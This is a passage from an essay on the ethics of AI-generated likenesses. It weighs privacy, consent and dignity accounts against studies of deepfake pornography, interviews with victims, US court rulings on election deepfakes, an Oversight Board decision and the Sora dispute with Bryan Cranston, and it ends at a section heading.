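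In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing genuine intimate images, and slightly more blameworthy. This finding supports Keren-Paz's claim about the public, but is harder to reconcile with the view that only true details can violate sexual privacy, since genuine images reveal much more.

Someone who thinks the real wrong is damage to reputation could reply that labels don't work. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides some support for this. In one of its three experiments, 275 Americans watched a video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 among people who saw a deepfake with no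 warning, and 0.62 among people who had been warned that this particular video was a deepfake. In a comparison group, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, and the average was −0.29.

The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. The rest remained even among people who said they believed the warning. Each group had only about 40 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task may have encouraged participants to use the video, since they were judging a fictional man in a fictional story.

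So a labelled fake can still damage someone's reputation, and reputation could be the complaint even though the label failed. But if reputation were the whole complaint, a label that removes more than half of a video's influence should have made the pornography seem at least slightly less wrong, and it didn't. Reputation could still be the whole complaint if labels work much worse for sex than for bribery, which is roughly what George suspects.

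### Permission, content and purpose

In *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. Each person judged three of 18 versions. The maker was either an intimate partner or a stranger. The video showed the participant performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something, and the maker wanted it for entertainment, for sexual pleasure or to cause harm. The participant had not given permission in any version, so all 18 are wrong under a strict consent test.

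Only 32 percent of participants found it unacceptable for a partner to make a video of them playing a sport if it was for entertainment. The figure rose to 45 percent if the video showed them saying something. At least 82 percent objected to the making of each sexual video. These results count against Sturino's rule, which requires permission for even the most harmless picture, and fit Benn's more selective rule much better.

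A vaguer question can make people seem to support a general consent rule. In an Ipsos poll reported in Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84 percent of respondents agreed that individuals should be protected from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. But people who hear that question probably think of scams and pornography, not of a partner who puts them in a tennis match for fun.

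The maker's purpose also mattered. Participants in the study by Brigham and colleagues were much more tolerant of videos made for entertainment than of videos made to harm them. A harmless scene did far less to make a video acceptable if the maker wanted it for sexual pleasure. One participant found such a video by a stranger creepy "even if it's just sports". Playing a sport is neither private nor humiliating, so the objection must be to the use. The dignity account explains this well, because the stranger treats the person depicted as an object for his pleasure. A defender of the consent account could answer that permission matters more for sexual uses than for others, but would still have to explain why.

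Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, found a similar pattern in a much larger study of 7,231 respondents in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Judgments varied with who the target was, the relationship involved and what happened to the picture afterwards.

Permission may still matter. Brigham and colleagues also asked about genuine intimate pictures that partners make with each other's consent. Of 154 people who had judged a partner's fabricated sexual video, 116 found the genuine, consensual pictures totally acceptable, while none found the fabricated video totally acceptable. Most of these people evidently do not think that sexual pictures are degrading in themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of picture differ in whether they are real as well as in whether they were agreed to.

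To test the dignity account properly, researchers would have to vary consent and degradation separately. They could ask people about a fabricated picture of a comedian falling face-first into a cake and a respectful fabricated picture of her, each made with and without her consent. Brigham and colleagues, like Kugler and Pace, asked only about fabrications made without consent, so their results cannot show whether people would object to a degrading picture that its subject had approved.

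Participants' explanations favour the consent account, though not decisively. The most common reason for objecting was lack of consent, followed by harm to reputation or to the body. Fewer than a quarter of the explanations mentioned privacy, and it came up about as often for sexual scenes as for others, which suggests that the participants who mentioned it meant control more than secrecy. But the vignettes stated that participants had been unaware of the video, which may have made them think of consent. The vignettes did not mention privacy or respect. Some answers, such as "It's a violation of my body and it is disrespectful", also fit more than one account.

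Respondents agreed much less about viewers. In the typical version, 94 percent objected to sharing the video but only 53 percent to searching for it. This fits poorly with the privacy account, since the people who search are the ones who look. Brigham and colleagues suggest that responsibility online is spread over so many people that no single viewer feels much of it. If so, the result may reflect how people excuse themselves more than what is wrong with the video.

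Face-swapped videos also use a second person's body. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ as a Function of Facial Versus Body Likenesses*, 321 people read about victims whose face or body someone had used. They considered the two cases equally criminal, but their judgements of blame and expected harm differed between them. Viewers usually can't recognise the person whose body appears, so her complaint is unlikely to be about reputation. The consent account explains her complaint because she did not agree, and the dignity account explains it because someone treated her body as mere material.

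### What people in the pictures say

People who imagine themselves in a fabricated video may misjudge how they would feel. In June 2024 researchers interviewed 25 Australians, of whom 15 had experienced sexual deepfake abuse and 10 had committed it. Of the two papers that draw on these interviews, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on motives, and *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on effects.

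The victims' words do not match the three accounts neatly. A woman the researchers call Poppy said she felt violated, vulnerable, exposed and betrayed. "Exposed" suggests privacy and "betrayed" a breach of trust, while "violated" could fit any of the accounts. Poppy knew the pictures were fake, and described them as "something of me that wasn't me", but she still felt exposed.

Others described an attempt to demean them. Stella said her former partner wanted to humiliate her in front of her family because she was leaving him. Ashanti thought the man who targeted her wanted to make women feel "less than". Some perpetrators confirmed that this happens. Jesse, angry about a break-up, sent sexual deepfakes of a former lover to workplace chat groups and to a group that included her adult daughter.

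But other perpetrators described no wish to degrade anyone. Louis was proud of his technical skill, and his friends admired it. Luca made sexual pictures of male friends for their bachelor parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Perpetrators have a reason to make their motives sound innocent. But even if they are honest, the dignity account can still apply because it does not require malice. Someone can use a woman as raw material for a clever picture without meaning her any harm.

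Zara's experience is closer to the consent account. After she turned down a male friend, he threatened to make naked pictures of her and claim that she had sent them. The threat alone was enough to make her constantly anxious, whether or not he ever made a picture. She spoke of women losing their agency and control.

Flynn and colleagues think the most distinctive harm of deepfakes is the burden of proving they are fake. Somebody put sexual deepfakes of Taylor on a fake OnlyFans page in her name, and one of her managers followed the page, thinking it was her side job. A reliable label might have spared her from having to explain to the manager that the images were fake. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a student, Riya, who came under pressure to resign from all her student organisations after other students circulated sexual pictures with her face. Her mother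 told her to give up her studies.

Other research finds a similar mix of complaints. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that victims describe humiliation, violation, anxiety and loss of control over their image. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2026), based on Reddit posts, describes emotional harm and damaged relationships among victims and bystanders, and guilt among perpetrators.

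Counting these words would not show which account is right. The Australian interviewers asked victims how the abuse had affected them, so the victims could be expected to talk about harm. The researchers found them through a recruitment company's database, and people with the worst experiences may have preferred not to take part.

A victim's own assessment can't always be final either. Emilia said that a fabricated nude of her "got shown around", yet she called it "a very stupid joke that went too far". Talia wondered whether the man who targeted her was really bad, since he had never hit her. Flynn and colleagues suggest that playing down the abuse may be a way of coping with it. De Ruiter's test is whether the person would object, so it would seem to weaken the complaint of a victim who has talked herself out of objecting, which seems unfair to her.

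### What they ask for

Ashanti wanted to know that the picture was "completely gone", and several others worried that they could never be sure of this. For Kim, not knowing who had a picture was as bad as the picture itself. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites research with victims who found the platforms' reporting systems opaque, hostile and ineffective. The wish for removal fits the privacy and consent accounts about equally well, because deletion stops people looking at the picture and ends a use that the person never allowed.

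Kugler and Pace found that Americans overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for people who make pornographic deepfakes, but only three of the 15 Australian victims tried to report theirs to the police, who took no action. Zara was too embarrassed to tell anyone. Riya wanted legal help but feared that a complaint would attract the media and provoke more abuse. They might have welcomed a punishment that required no further publicity, so their silence doesn't show that they thought the wrong was minor.

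Some victims also wanted others to take them seriously. The police told Kim to change her phone number and told Talia to delete the photo. Talia complained that they "didn't think it was a big enough deal". Being taken seriously is closer to the acknowledgement that the dignity account recommends, and deleting the file would not provide it.

All these people were responding to sexual pictures or threats to make them. Someone depicted in a fake advertisement, as Kelly Clarkson was, might instead ask for the advertiser's profits.

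## Deciding cases about public figures

Fame makes a person's likeness valuable. An advertiser could profit from using Kelly Clarkson's face without permission because millions of people recognise it. Power gives other people good reasons to criticise and mock whoever holds it. Fame and power both affect what a depicted person can reasonably object to, but the three accounts treat them differently.

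### How fame and power change each account

Under the privacy account, politicians are entitled to less privacy than other people, because voters may need to know about a president's failing memory or a finance minister's secret bank account. Fame alone is a weaker reason to limit someone's privacy. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had failed to protect Princess Caroline of Monaco from magazines that printed photographs of her daily life. She held no public office, and the pictures contributed to no debate of general interest.

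The public-interest exception is also weaker for fabrications than for genuine records. A newspaper might justify printing a real photograph of a health minister as a patient in a cancer ward, since readers learn something about his ability to do the job. They learn nothing about it from a fabricated photograph of the same scene, so its maker needs a different justification, such as satire, which can make a point without reporting a fact.

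The consent account by itself treats public figures like everyone else. A prime minister has as much claim to her own face as anyone has to theirs, so a strict consent rule would let her veto satire that uses it. Benn's more selective rule has the same problem, because it includes fake political speeches among the uses that need permission. De Ruiter's test, which depends on whether the person would object, may make the problem worse, since people are more likely to object to sharper jokes about them.

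Nobody asks politicians whether they agree to ridicule, and they cannot refuse it and keep the job. It therefore seems more honest for defenders to say that the public's interest in mocking its rulers outweighs a ruler's authority over her own face than to say that politicians consent by running for office. Kirkpatrick's version limits the damage to satire, because it restricts only software that simulates a person's presence and leaves satirists free to draw, write or hire an impressionist. Politicians could still veto the use of that software, which lets somebody with a phone make what used to require a television studio.

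The dignity account gives everyone the same protection, since holding power does not make a person less than an equal. Because ridicule usually lowers its target, the account might seem to condemn ridicule of the powerful. Waldron's idea of equal rank offers a solution, since it implies that a picture violates a ruler's dignity only if it puts her below everybody else's level. A joke that shows her as vain or incompetent brings her closer to that level, and jokes about what she did in office rarely put her below it. A picture that presents her as inferior because she is a woman does put her below it, however much power she has.

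### Two videos of the same prime minister

Suppose a prime minister has closed several hospitals, and a comedian generates a realistic video of her running a market stall and auctioning off the beds. The word "parody" stays on the screen throughout.

Suppose a fabricated video satirizes a public figure over closures she decided on. The video is not wrong on the privacy account, because the closures are public business and the scene exposes nothing personal. On a strict consent account, it wrongs her, and only a separate exception for satire could make it permissible. It is permissible on the dignity account, because the joke is about her responsibility for a decision she made.

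Suppose somebody uses the same software to make a sexual video of her and labels it "AI-generated". Her office gives the public no legitimate interest in her naked body, so on the privacy account her complaint is as strong as that of the colleague in the fabricated nude. It also faces the same objection, that an invented body reveals nothing about her. On the consent account the video is wrong, and an exception for satire wouldn't cover it because it isn't satirical. On the dignity account it is also wrong, because it treats her as a plaything and has nothing to do with how she governs.

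The maker might add a political point. Suppose the video shows her having sex with the owner of a private hospital chain, and he says it means she is "in bed with" the industry. A privacy rule would still forbid it. Under a consent rule, the verdict depends on how broad the exception for satire is. Under the dignity account, we would ask what the sex adds. A picture of the two of them in pyjamas under one blanket would make the same criticism, so the explicit version seems to add only humiliation. This is a sensible moral judgment, but a court that applied it would have to decide how crude a joke needs to be, and American courts have been unwilling to do that since Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988), a case about a parody of a drinks advertisement that mocked a preacher.

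### Hustler Magazine v. Falwell

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a parody of Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking the liqueur. The parody used a photograph of Jerry Falwell, a Baptist minister who led the conservative group Moral Majority. In an invented interview, he recalled that his first time was drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom of the page not to take the parody seriously.

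Jerry Falwell sued Hustler magazine over a parody interview, claiming invasion of privacy, libel and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge rejected the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the interview as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for whether it was true. The interview contained no such statement, since reasonable readers would not have believed it.

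Falwell's lawyers had argued that the parody was so outrageous that it deserved no protection. The Court replied that "outrageousness" has an "inherent subjectiveness" in political debate, and that using it as a standard would let jurors punish a speaker because they disliked his views. It also said that *Hustler*'s intent to hurt Falwell did not matter, since cartoonists often want to wound their targets. The justices called the parody at best a poor relation of the political cartoon, but they knew of no principled way to separate the two.

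The ruling in *Hustler v. Falwell* fully protects the comic video of the prime minister. It also supports the worry that jurors would judge degradation by their own tastes, though a narrow rule against realistic sexual pictures might still be upheld. *Hustler* had printed an ordinary photograph beside crude text, so the Court had no reason to consider whether a realistic sexual video of Falwell would have been different. The prime minister's strongest argument in an American court would be that such a video is different.

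Falwell's mother, whom the parody also depicted, had grounds for complaint. She held no public position, and *Hustler* used her only to embarrass her son. Satire of powerful people often uses their relatives in this way, but the reasons for tolerating such satire apply much less to the relatives.

### American rulings on election deepfakes

A deceptive video of a candidate is different because it can contain a false statement of fact. Several American states have therefore passed laws against election deepfakes. Since 2024, courts have blocked or struck down most of the laws they have examined closely.

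The best-known case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without mentioning this, and his post received over 100 million views. California's governor said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed a law, AB 2839.

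Starting 120 days before an election, the California law prohibited people from knowingly distributing realistic fabrications of a candidate that were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received one could sue. The law allowed satire only if a label appeared throughout the video, in text as large as the largest text in it. On the video by Kohls, the plaintiff, the label would have filled the screen. In its *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and suspended nearly all of it two weeks after the governor signed it.

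The same judge, John Mendez, struck the law down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Mendez accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found the law too broad and too vague. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fabrications that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. Mendez wrote that the compulsory label "would kill the joke". California could instead have banned lies about when and where to vote, relied on fact-checking, or allowed only candidates who had actually suffered harm to sue.

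Mendez's confidence in fact-checking is questionable. In *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Los Angeles Times that counter-speech "is not an adequate remedy". Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment gives him some support, since a warning removed only part of the fake confession's influence. Still, a partial remedy may be better than one that lets any offended viewer sue a comedian.

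The suggestion about who may sue matters more for the three accounts because it affects which wrong the law addresses. A law that lets every recipient sue treats the wrong as deception of voters, while one that lets only injured candidates sue treats it as damage to reputation and becomes a form of defamation. Neither complaint depends on privacy, consent or dignity. A dignity rule would also have been hard to apply to Kohls's video. The video's supporters could say that the "diversity hire" line mocks how a party chooses its candidates, while its critics could say that it presents a Black woman as unfit for office because of her race and sex.

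Mendez had also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes arguments about AB 2655 that the challengers filed in the appeals court in March 2026.

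In January 2026, a judge struck down Hawaii's law in a case brought by the satirical website the Babylon Bee. The law banned recklessly distributing deceptive political advertisements that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing votes, unless they carried a prominent disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), from a blog by law professors, quotes the judge's objection that speakers would have to guess what counted as a "risk" and officials could decide according to their own politics. The state's expert agreed that teaching voters to spot deepfakes would help, but said it would take more resources than a ban. The judge replied that a state may not sacrifice free speech to save effort.

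In Montana a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained to the state. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its deepfake law, but only against the committee and its treasurer (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the ruling let them use their planned advertisements in the November election. The flyers falsely attributed a political message to candidates who never chose it, but they did not degrade anyone, because a pride flag doesn't make a candidate look inferior, whatever the committee hoped voters would think.

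Minnesota's law is the closest to a consent rule. It criminalizes distributing a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent shortly before an election, with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. The senator who approved a fake clip of her own flood rescue would therefore not violate it.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the judges thought Kohls's labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the law, because a reasonable person would not take them as real. Franson's post might be illegal, but she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute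 (2026) objected in a petition for rehearing that the law depends on how realistic a video is and has no exception for disclaimers.

The petition failed, and no court has yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page that the lawyers have kept up to date, says the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state wants X's suit dismissed as well. Franson's part in the case also shows a weakness in labels. Kohls's video had one, but it disappeared when a more famous person shared the clip.

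Legislators have treated sexual fabrications differently. In May 2026 Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban AI nudification. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, and a court has twice refused to block it. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. This ruling, much like the one against Franson, was about delay, so it doesn't show that the ban will survive a full challenge.

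### The Oversight Board and two nude images

Companies can forbid more than American legislators can, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024 it decided two cases about sexual images of famous women.

One picture, posted on Instagram, was AI-made and showed a naked woman who resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography, but Meta closed the report automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. The user's appeal was also closed automatically, and Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case. The other picture, from a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a man groping a naked woman who resembled an American public figure. Meta had already removed it and added it to a database used to find copies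 automatically. Meta had relied partly on news coverage to decide what to add, and the picture of the Indian woman had received none. The Board worried that relying on news coverage would leave out most victims, since few are famous enough to make the news.

The Board agreed that both pictures broke Meta's rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshops or drawings", but recommended moving the rule from the policy on bullying and harassment to the policy on adult sexual exploitation, replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and using a broader term than "photoshop". It reasoned that a rule about harassment focuses on direct attacks on a person, whereas these pictures are wrong because the person did not consent and because spreading them causes harm. It also thought that labeling the pictures would not be enough, because the harm comes from people sharing and looking at them, not just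 from mistaking them for real ones.

The change of wording has practical advantages. A fan who posts a flattering nude of an actress may feel no hostility towards her and could argue that the picture is not derogatory, but he can't argue that she agreed to it. However, moderators can't easily tell whether a stranger consented, so the Board treated signs that a sexual image is AI-generated as evidence that the person did not consent. An adult performer who had licensed such a picture might then have to prove it.

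The Board's rule requires permission only for sexual pictures, so it is not a pure consent rule. A pure consent rule would have required Meta to remove every unauthorised AI picture of a public figure, including the one of the prime minister at her market stall. Benn's rule has the same structure, and both rules need some further reason for singling out sex.

### Bryan Cranston and Sora

A dispute in October 2025 concerned harmless videos. OpenAI had just released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. OpenAI's policy required living people to opt in before users could generate their voice or likeness, but some early users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. One was a selfie video of him with the late Michael Jackson. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union.

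Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement on 20 October. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations, said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The parties also expressed support for the NO FAKES Act.

The statement identifies the wrong as the use of Cranston's voice and likeness without consent or compensation, and says that performers have a right to decide "how and whether they can be simulated". It doesn't describe the videos as humiliating or intrusive, so it fits the consent account almost entirely. The selfie video is about as innocent as the picture of the colleague on the Moon.

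Cranston's complaint still seems stronger than hers. He earns his living by performing, and a company was offering the public a tool that could produce performances by him. Sean Astin, the union's president, warned of "massive misappropriation" of performers' voices and likenesses. One selfie video costs Cranston no money, but if making them became common, actors could lose a great deal of work. This is partly an argument about money, which is why the statement mentions compensation. Cranston himself spoke of a "personal and professional right" to manage copies of his voice and likeness, and someone who has never acted would have an equal claim to the personal part of that right.

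An opt-in rule that covers everybody also covers politicians. If the prime minister hasn't opted in, the comedian cannot use OpenAI's app to make the hospital video. OpenAI is free to run its app this way, and the comedian can look for another tool. But if every major company adopted the same rule, politicians would have much of the veto over realistic satire that American courts have refused to give them.

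### People who become famous against their will

Suppose a man cries on camera when his football team is relegated, and millions of people share the clip. Strangers then generate videos of him sobbing at a wedding, in a supermarket queue and at the birth of his child. More people may recognise him that week than recognise most government ministers.

American law has struggled with people who become newsworthy against their will. In 1952 escaped convicts held James Hill, his wife and their five children hostage in their Pennsylvania home, then released them unharmed. The family moved away and avoided publicity. Three years later *Life* magazine promoted a violent play about a hostage-taking by photographing its actors in the Hills' former house, and told readers that the play re-enacted the family's ordeal. The pictures were in effect fabricated depictions of the Hills. The family sued under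 New York's privacy law, but in 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that, because the subject was of public interest, they had to prove that *Life* had published the falsehood knowingly or recklessly.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a libel case, the Court paid more attention to the person. It reasoned that public figures have usually chosen to influence events and can easily answer their critics, and that it must be very rare to become one without choosing to. By this standard, the football fan is a private person. *Hustler v. Falwell* limits claims by public figures, so it might not prevent him from suing. However, a later ruling also protects some hurtful speech about private people when it concerns a public issue.

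The *Gertz* approach fits the three accounts better than counting how many people recognise a face. On the privacy account, the fan's tears at the match are public, but the rest of his life is as private as it was before. On the consent account, some people think politicians agree to ridicule by running for office, but the fan never ran. The dignity account tolerates mockery of the powerful because it brings them closer to everyone else's level, and the fan was already at that level. A single joke about his tears may be harmless, but thousands of videos that make a stranger's likeness cry for amusement are harder to excuse.

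His position could change if he used his fame. If he sold T-shirts with his crying face on them, he could hardly object to jokes about the T-shirts, and if he ran for mayor, voters could mock his plans for the city. Neither choice would justify making a sexual video of him.

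## Deciding cases about cartoons and drawings

Cartoonists put real people into invented scenes long before software could. Hardly anyone thinks they should ask permission first, even though a cartoon can be crueller than many realistic fakes.

Suppose some pupils who dislike their geography teacher, Helen Marsh, want a picture of her on her hands and knees, eating from a dog's bowl. They could turn her portrait on the school website into a photorealistic fake, then use a filter to make it look like an ink drawing. They could instead ask an image generator for a cartoon, describing her (grey bob, round glasses, green coat) without uploading a photograph. Or one of them could draw her by hand. In each case, they write her name underneath, so everybody at the school knows who it is. The hand drawing is not a synthetic likeness, because no software made it, but it shows the same person in the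 same scene.

### What changes as realism falls

On the dignity account, very little changes, because every version presents Marsh as an animal. A pupil who pins the drawing to the classroom door shows her the same contempt as one who shares the fake. Realism may make the humiliation worse, because viewers seem to see her own body. But a dignity rule that covers only realistic pictures needs a further justification, such as the freedom of cartoonists.

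The privacy account gives little reason to object to any of the four, since eating from a dog's bowl is not part of anyone's private life. If privacy includes a right not to have others tamper with one's social identity, realism matters more. The photorealistic version might make a parent wonder whether Marsh was ill, but a cartoon would not. A drawing can still reveal a secret. If a pupil who had seen Marsh's medical form drew her injecting insulin, the drawing would reveal her diabetes as effectively as a photograph.

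Under a strict consent rule, all four pictures are wrong, and so is every political cartoon. Sturino's comparison with Spider-Man leads to the same result, because Disney's rights in the character also cover hand-drawn copies. Few people would accept this result, so a defender of the consent account has to say which pictures need permission. Benn and Kirkpatrick give different answers.

### Records, depictions and "indistinguishable" clauses

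Sobel's distinction between records and depictions comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who studied how signs get their meaning. Peirce called a sign an index if it has a real connection to what it stands for, as smoke has to fire, and an icon if it resembles what it stands for. An ordinary photograph is both, while a drawing is only an icon. Noti-Victor explains in the Jotwell review that Sobel's analysis puts deepfakes closer to drawings than to documentary footage. The photorealistic picture of Marsh eating from a dog's bowl looks like a record of a real event, although the event never happened.

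A reason for regulating records may not be a reason for regulating depictions. A law against sharing secretly taken photographs of people undressing can be justified because the photographs show strangers what really happened in private. A fabricated photograph doesn't show them that, so a law against it needs another justification. For Sobel, the justification is that the depiction is outrageous, but legislators have instead used the language of facts and forgery.

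The TAKE IT DOWN Act treats a fabricated intimate picture as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The English offence of creating fabricated intimate images similarly requires that the image appear "to be, or to include, a photograph or film".

The American wording is odd because the wrong does not depend on anyone believing the picture, and Sobel argues that such wording leaves the laws seriously ambiguous. Suppose the man in the office stamps "AI-GENERATED" across the fabricated nude of his colleague. A judge who looks only at the face and body will find them indistinguishable from a photograph, but one who takes "as a whole" to include the stamp may conclude that the law does not apply, although the woman objects as much as before. The same problem arises if he shows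 her nude on the Moon without a helmet, because every detail looks photographic but nobody could think the picture was authentic.

The clause has a sensible purpose, which is to keep paintings and cartoons out of the criminal law. Legislators could do this with a word such as "photorealistic", which describes how a picture looks, not whether anyone could believe it. That would deal with the stamp and the Moon, but not with filters. If the man made the nude look like a pencil sketch, it would no longer be photorealistic, but everyone in the office would still recognise her. Some might also assume it was made from a real photograph, since people often use such filters on them. So a picture that is easy to tell from a photograph can still deceive people about what happened.

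Even a hand drawing can mislead people in much the same way as a doctored photograph. Where courts ban cameras, newspapers print sketches of trials, and readers rely on them as reports. If an artist drew a witness smirking at the victim's family when she had sat there in tears, the sketch would mislead readers about how she behaved. Sobel's distinction depends on how a picture was made, which viewers often have to guess.

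### Filters and Putnam's ant

Benn argues that a material connection survives editing, and counts making a photograph look hand-drawn or like a cartoon as a routine change, like cropping it or turning it sepia. The argument therefore covers the filtered picture. In Marsh's case, light from her face helped produce the website portrait, the portrait helped produce the fake, and the filter changed only the fake's style.

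This is compatible with Sobel's view that the fake is not a record. Benn is interested in the picture's causal link to Marsh, while Sobel is interested in its lack of a causal link to the scene with the bowl.

A picture of a teacher at a dog's bowl is not among Benn's examples of images that need consent, but it seems at least as serious as using someone's photograph to illustrate an article on obesity. If so, the photorealistic and filtered versions both need Marsh's consent.

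The cartoon that the pupils made from a text prompt is a harder case. It uses no photograph of Marsh, so her only obvious connection to it is that people recognise her. Benn doubts that this is enough, and cites an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawls across sand, and by chance its track looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam argues that the ant has not made a picture of Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and does not intend to depict anybody. Benn concludes that being identifiable matters only when combined with the right kind of causal connection.

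The example doesn't quite establish this, because the ant has neither a connection to Churchill nor an intention to depict him, and we cannot tell which absence explains why its track isn't a picture of him. The pupils, however, have sat through Marsh's lessons. Light from her face affected the cartoon only through their memories, but they certainly meant it to depict her, since they worded their prompt to get a picture of her.

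Benn allows in a footnote that an intention to depict someone might be enough, but leaves the case of wholly synthetic pornography unsettled. Elsewhere, Benn suggests that the maker's intention can be enough. This seems the better view, because otherwise the pupils could avoid Marsh's complaint by describing her carefully instead of uploading her portrait.

In a case closer to the ant's, a stranger abroad asks for a cartoon of "a tired teacher" and by chance gets one that looks exactly like Marsh. The stranger has not depicted her. But if one of her pupils finds the cartoon and posts it with her name, the pupil has turned it into a picture of her, just as someone could photograph the ant's track and sell it as a portrait of Churchill.

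If intention and recognisability are enough to require consent, Benn's argument has no obvious exemption for drawings. A hand-drawn sexual picture of a colleague would need her consent, which many people would accept. But Benn's examples also include fake political speeches, and cartoonists often invent words for politicians, so Benn would need a separate reason to allow such cartoons without consent.

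### An artist's skill and a person's data

Kirkpatrick, by contrast, exempts drawings as such. *Deepfakes at Face Value* gives the examples of a hobbyist who paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a public photograph, and an animator who draws a crude caricature of a politician doing embarrassing things he never did. Neither needs permission, because both are depicting someone. The artist looks at the person, interprets what they see and uses their own skill to make the picture. The result is a comment about the person and is not presented as something the person did.

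Deepfakes involve simulation, which does need permission. Software takes a person's biometric data, the measurable features of their face or voice, and uses it to create a new performance. Under this theory, the pupil's hand drawing of Marsh is therefore permissible, but the photorealistic fake is not. The filtered version is also impermissible, because software had already processed her face before the pupils changed the style.

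Suppose two pupils produce identical cartoons of Marsh. One drew hers while looking at the website portrait. The other uploaded the portrait and asked an app for a cartoon. The first cartoon is clearly a depiction, and the second looks like a simulation because the app processed Marsh's face.

Kirkpatrick could defend this result with the forged cheque, which wrongs the account holder even though it is for exactly the right amount. Where something came from can matter even when its content is unobjectionable. But a signature on a cheque purports to be the account holder's own act, and nobody would take either cartoon for an act of Marsh's. The app's cartoon has one feature of depiction, because it doesn't pretend to be her performance, but no artist's skill produced it, so it lacks the other. Kirkpatrick treats the two features as if they always occur together, so it is unclear how the theory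 applies when only one is present.

The cartoon from the text prompt shows that pupils can make a picture of someone without using either drawing skill or her biometric data, since the generator had no portrait of Marsh to process. Skill is also hard to use as a test for distinguishing drawings from generated images. A pupil who traces the portrait against a window uses hardly more skill than one who uploads it, and professional animators let software smooth and colour their lines.

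At the other extreme, a gifted painter could produce a picture of Marsh at the bowl that people mistook for a photograph. Kirkpatrick's distinction allows the painting and forbids the app's crude cartoon, though Marsh would surely mind the painting more. Kirkpatrick claims to explain only part of what makes deepfakes wrong, and could say that the painting wrongs her by degrading her or deceiving people. That reply is fair, but it leaves other accounts to explain most of what is wrong with hand-made pictures. The distinction would also be hard to enforce, because a head teacher shown the two identical cartoons could not tell which pupil had used the app.

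It might be better to rely only on whether a picture purports to show the person acting. This would fit Kirkpatrick's idea that each person should be the sole author of what they appear to do. Both cartoons would then be permissible, and a convincing painting might not be. The drawback is that the filtered fake would also be permissible if the filter were strong enough, even though the software had used Marsh's face to make it.

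### Franz Josef Strauss as a pig

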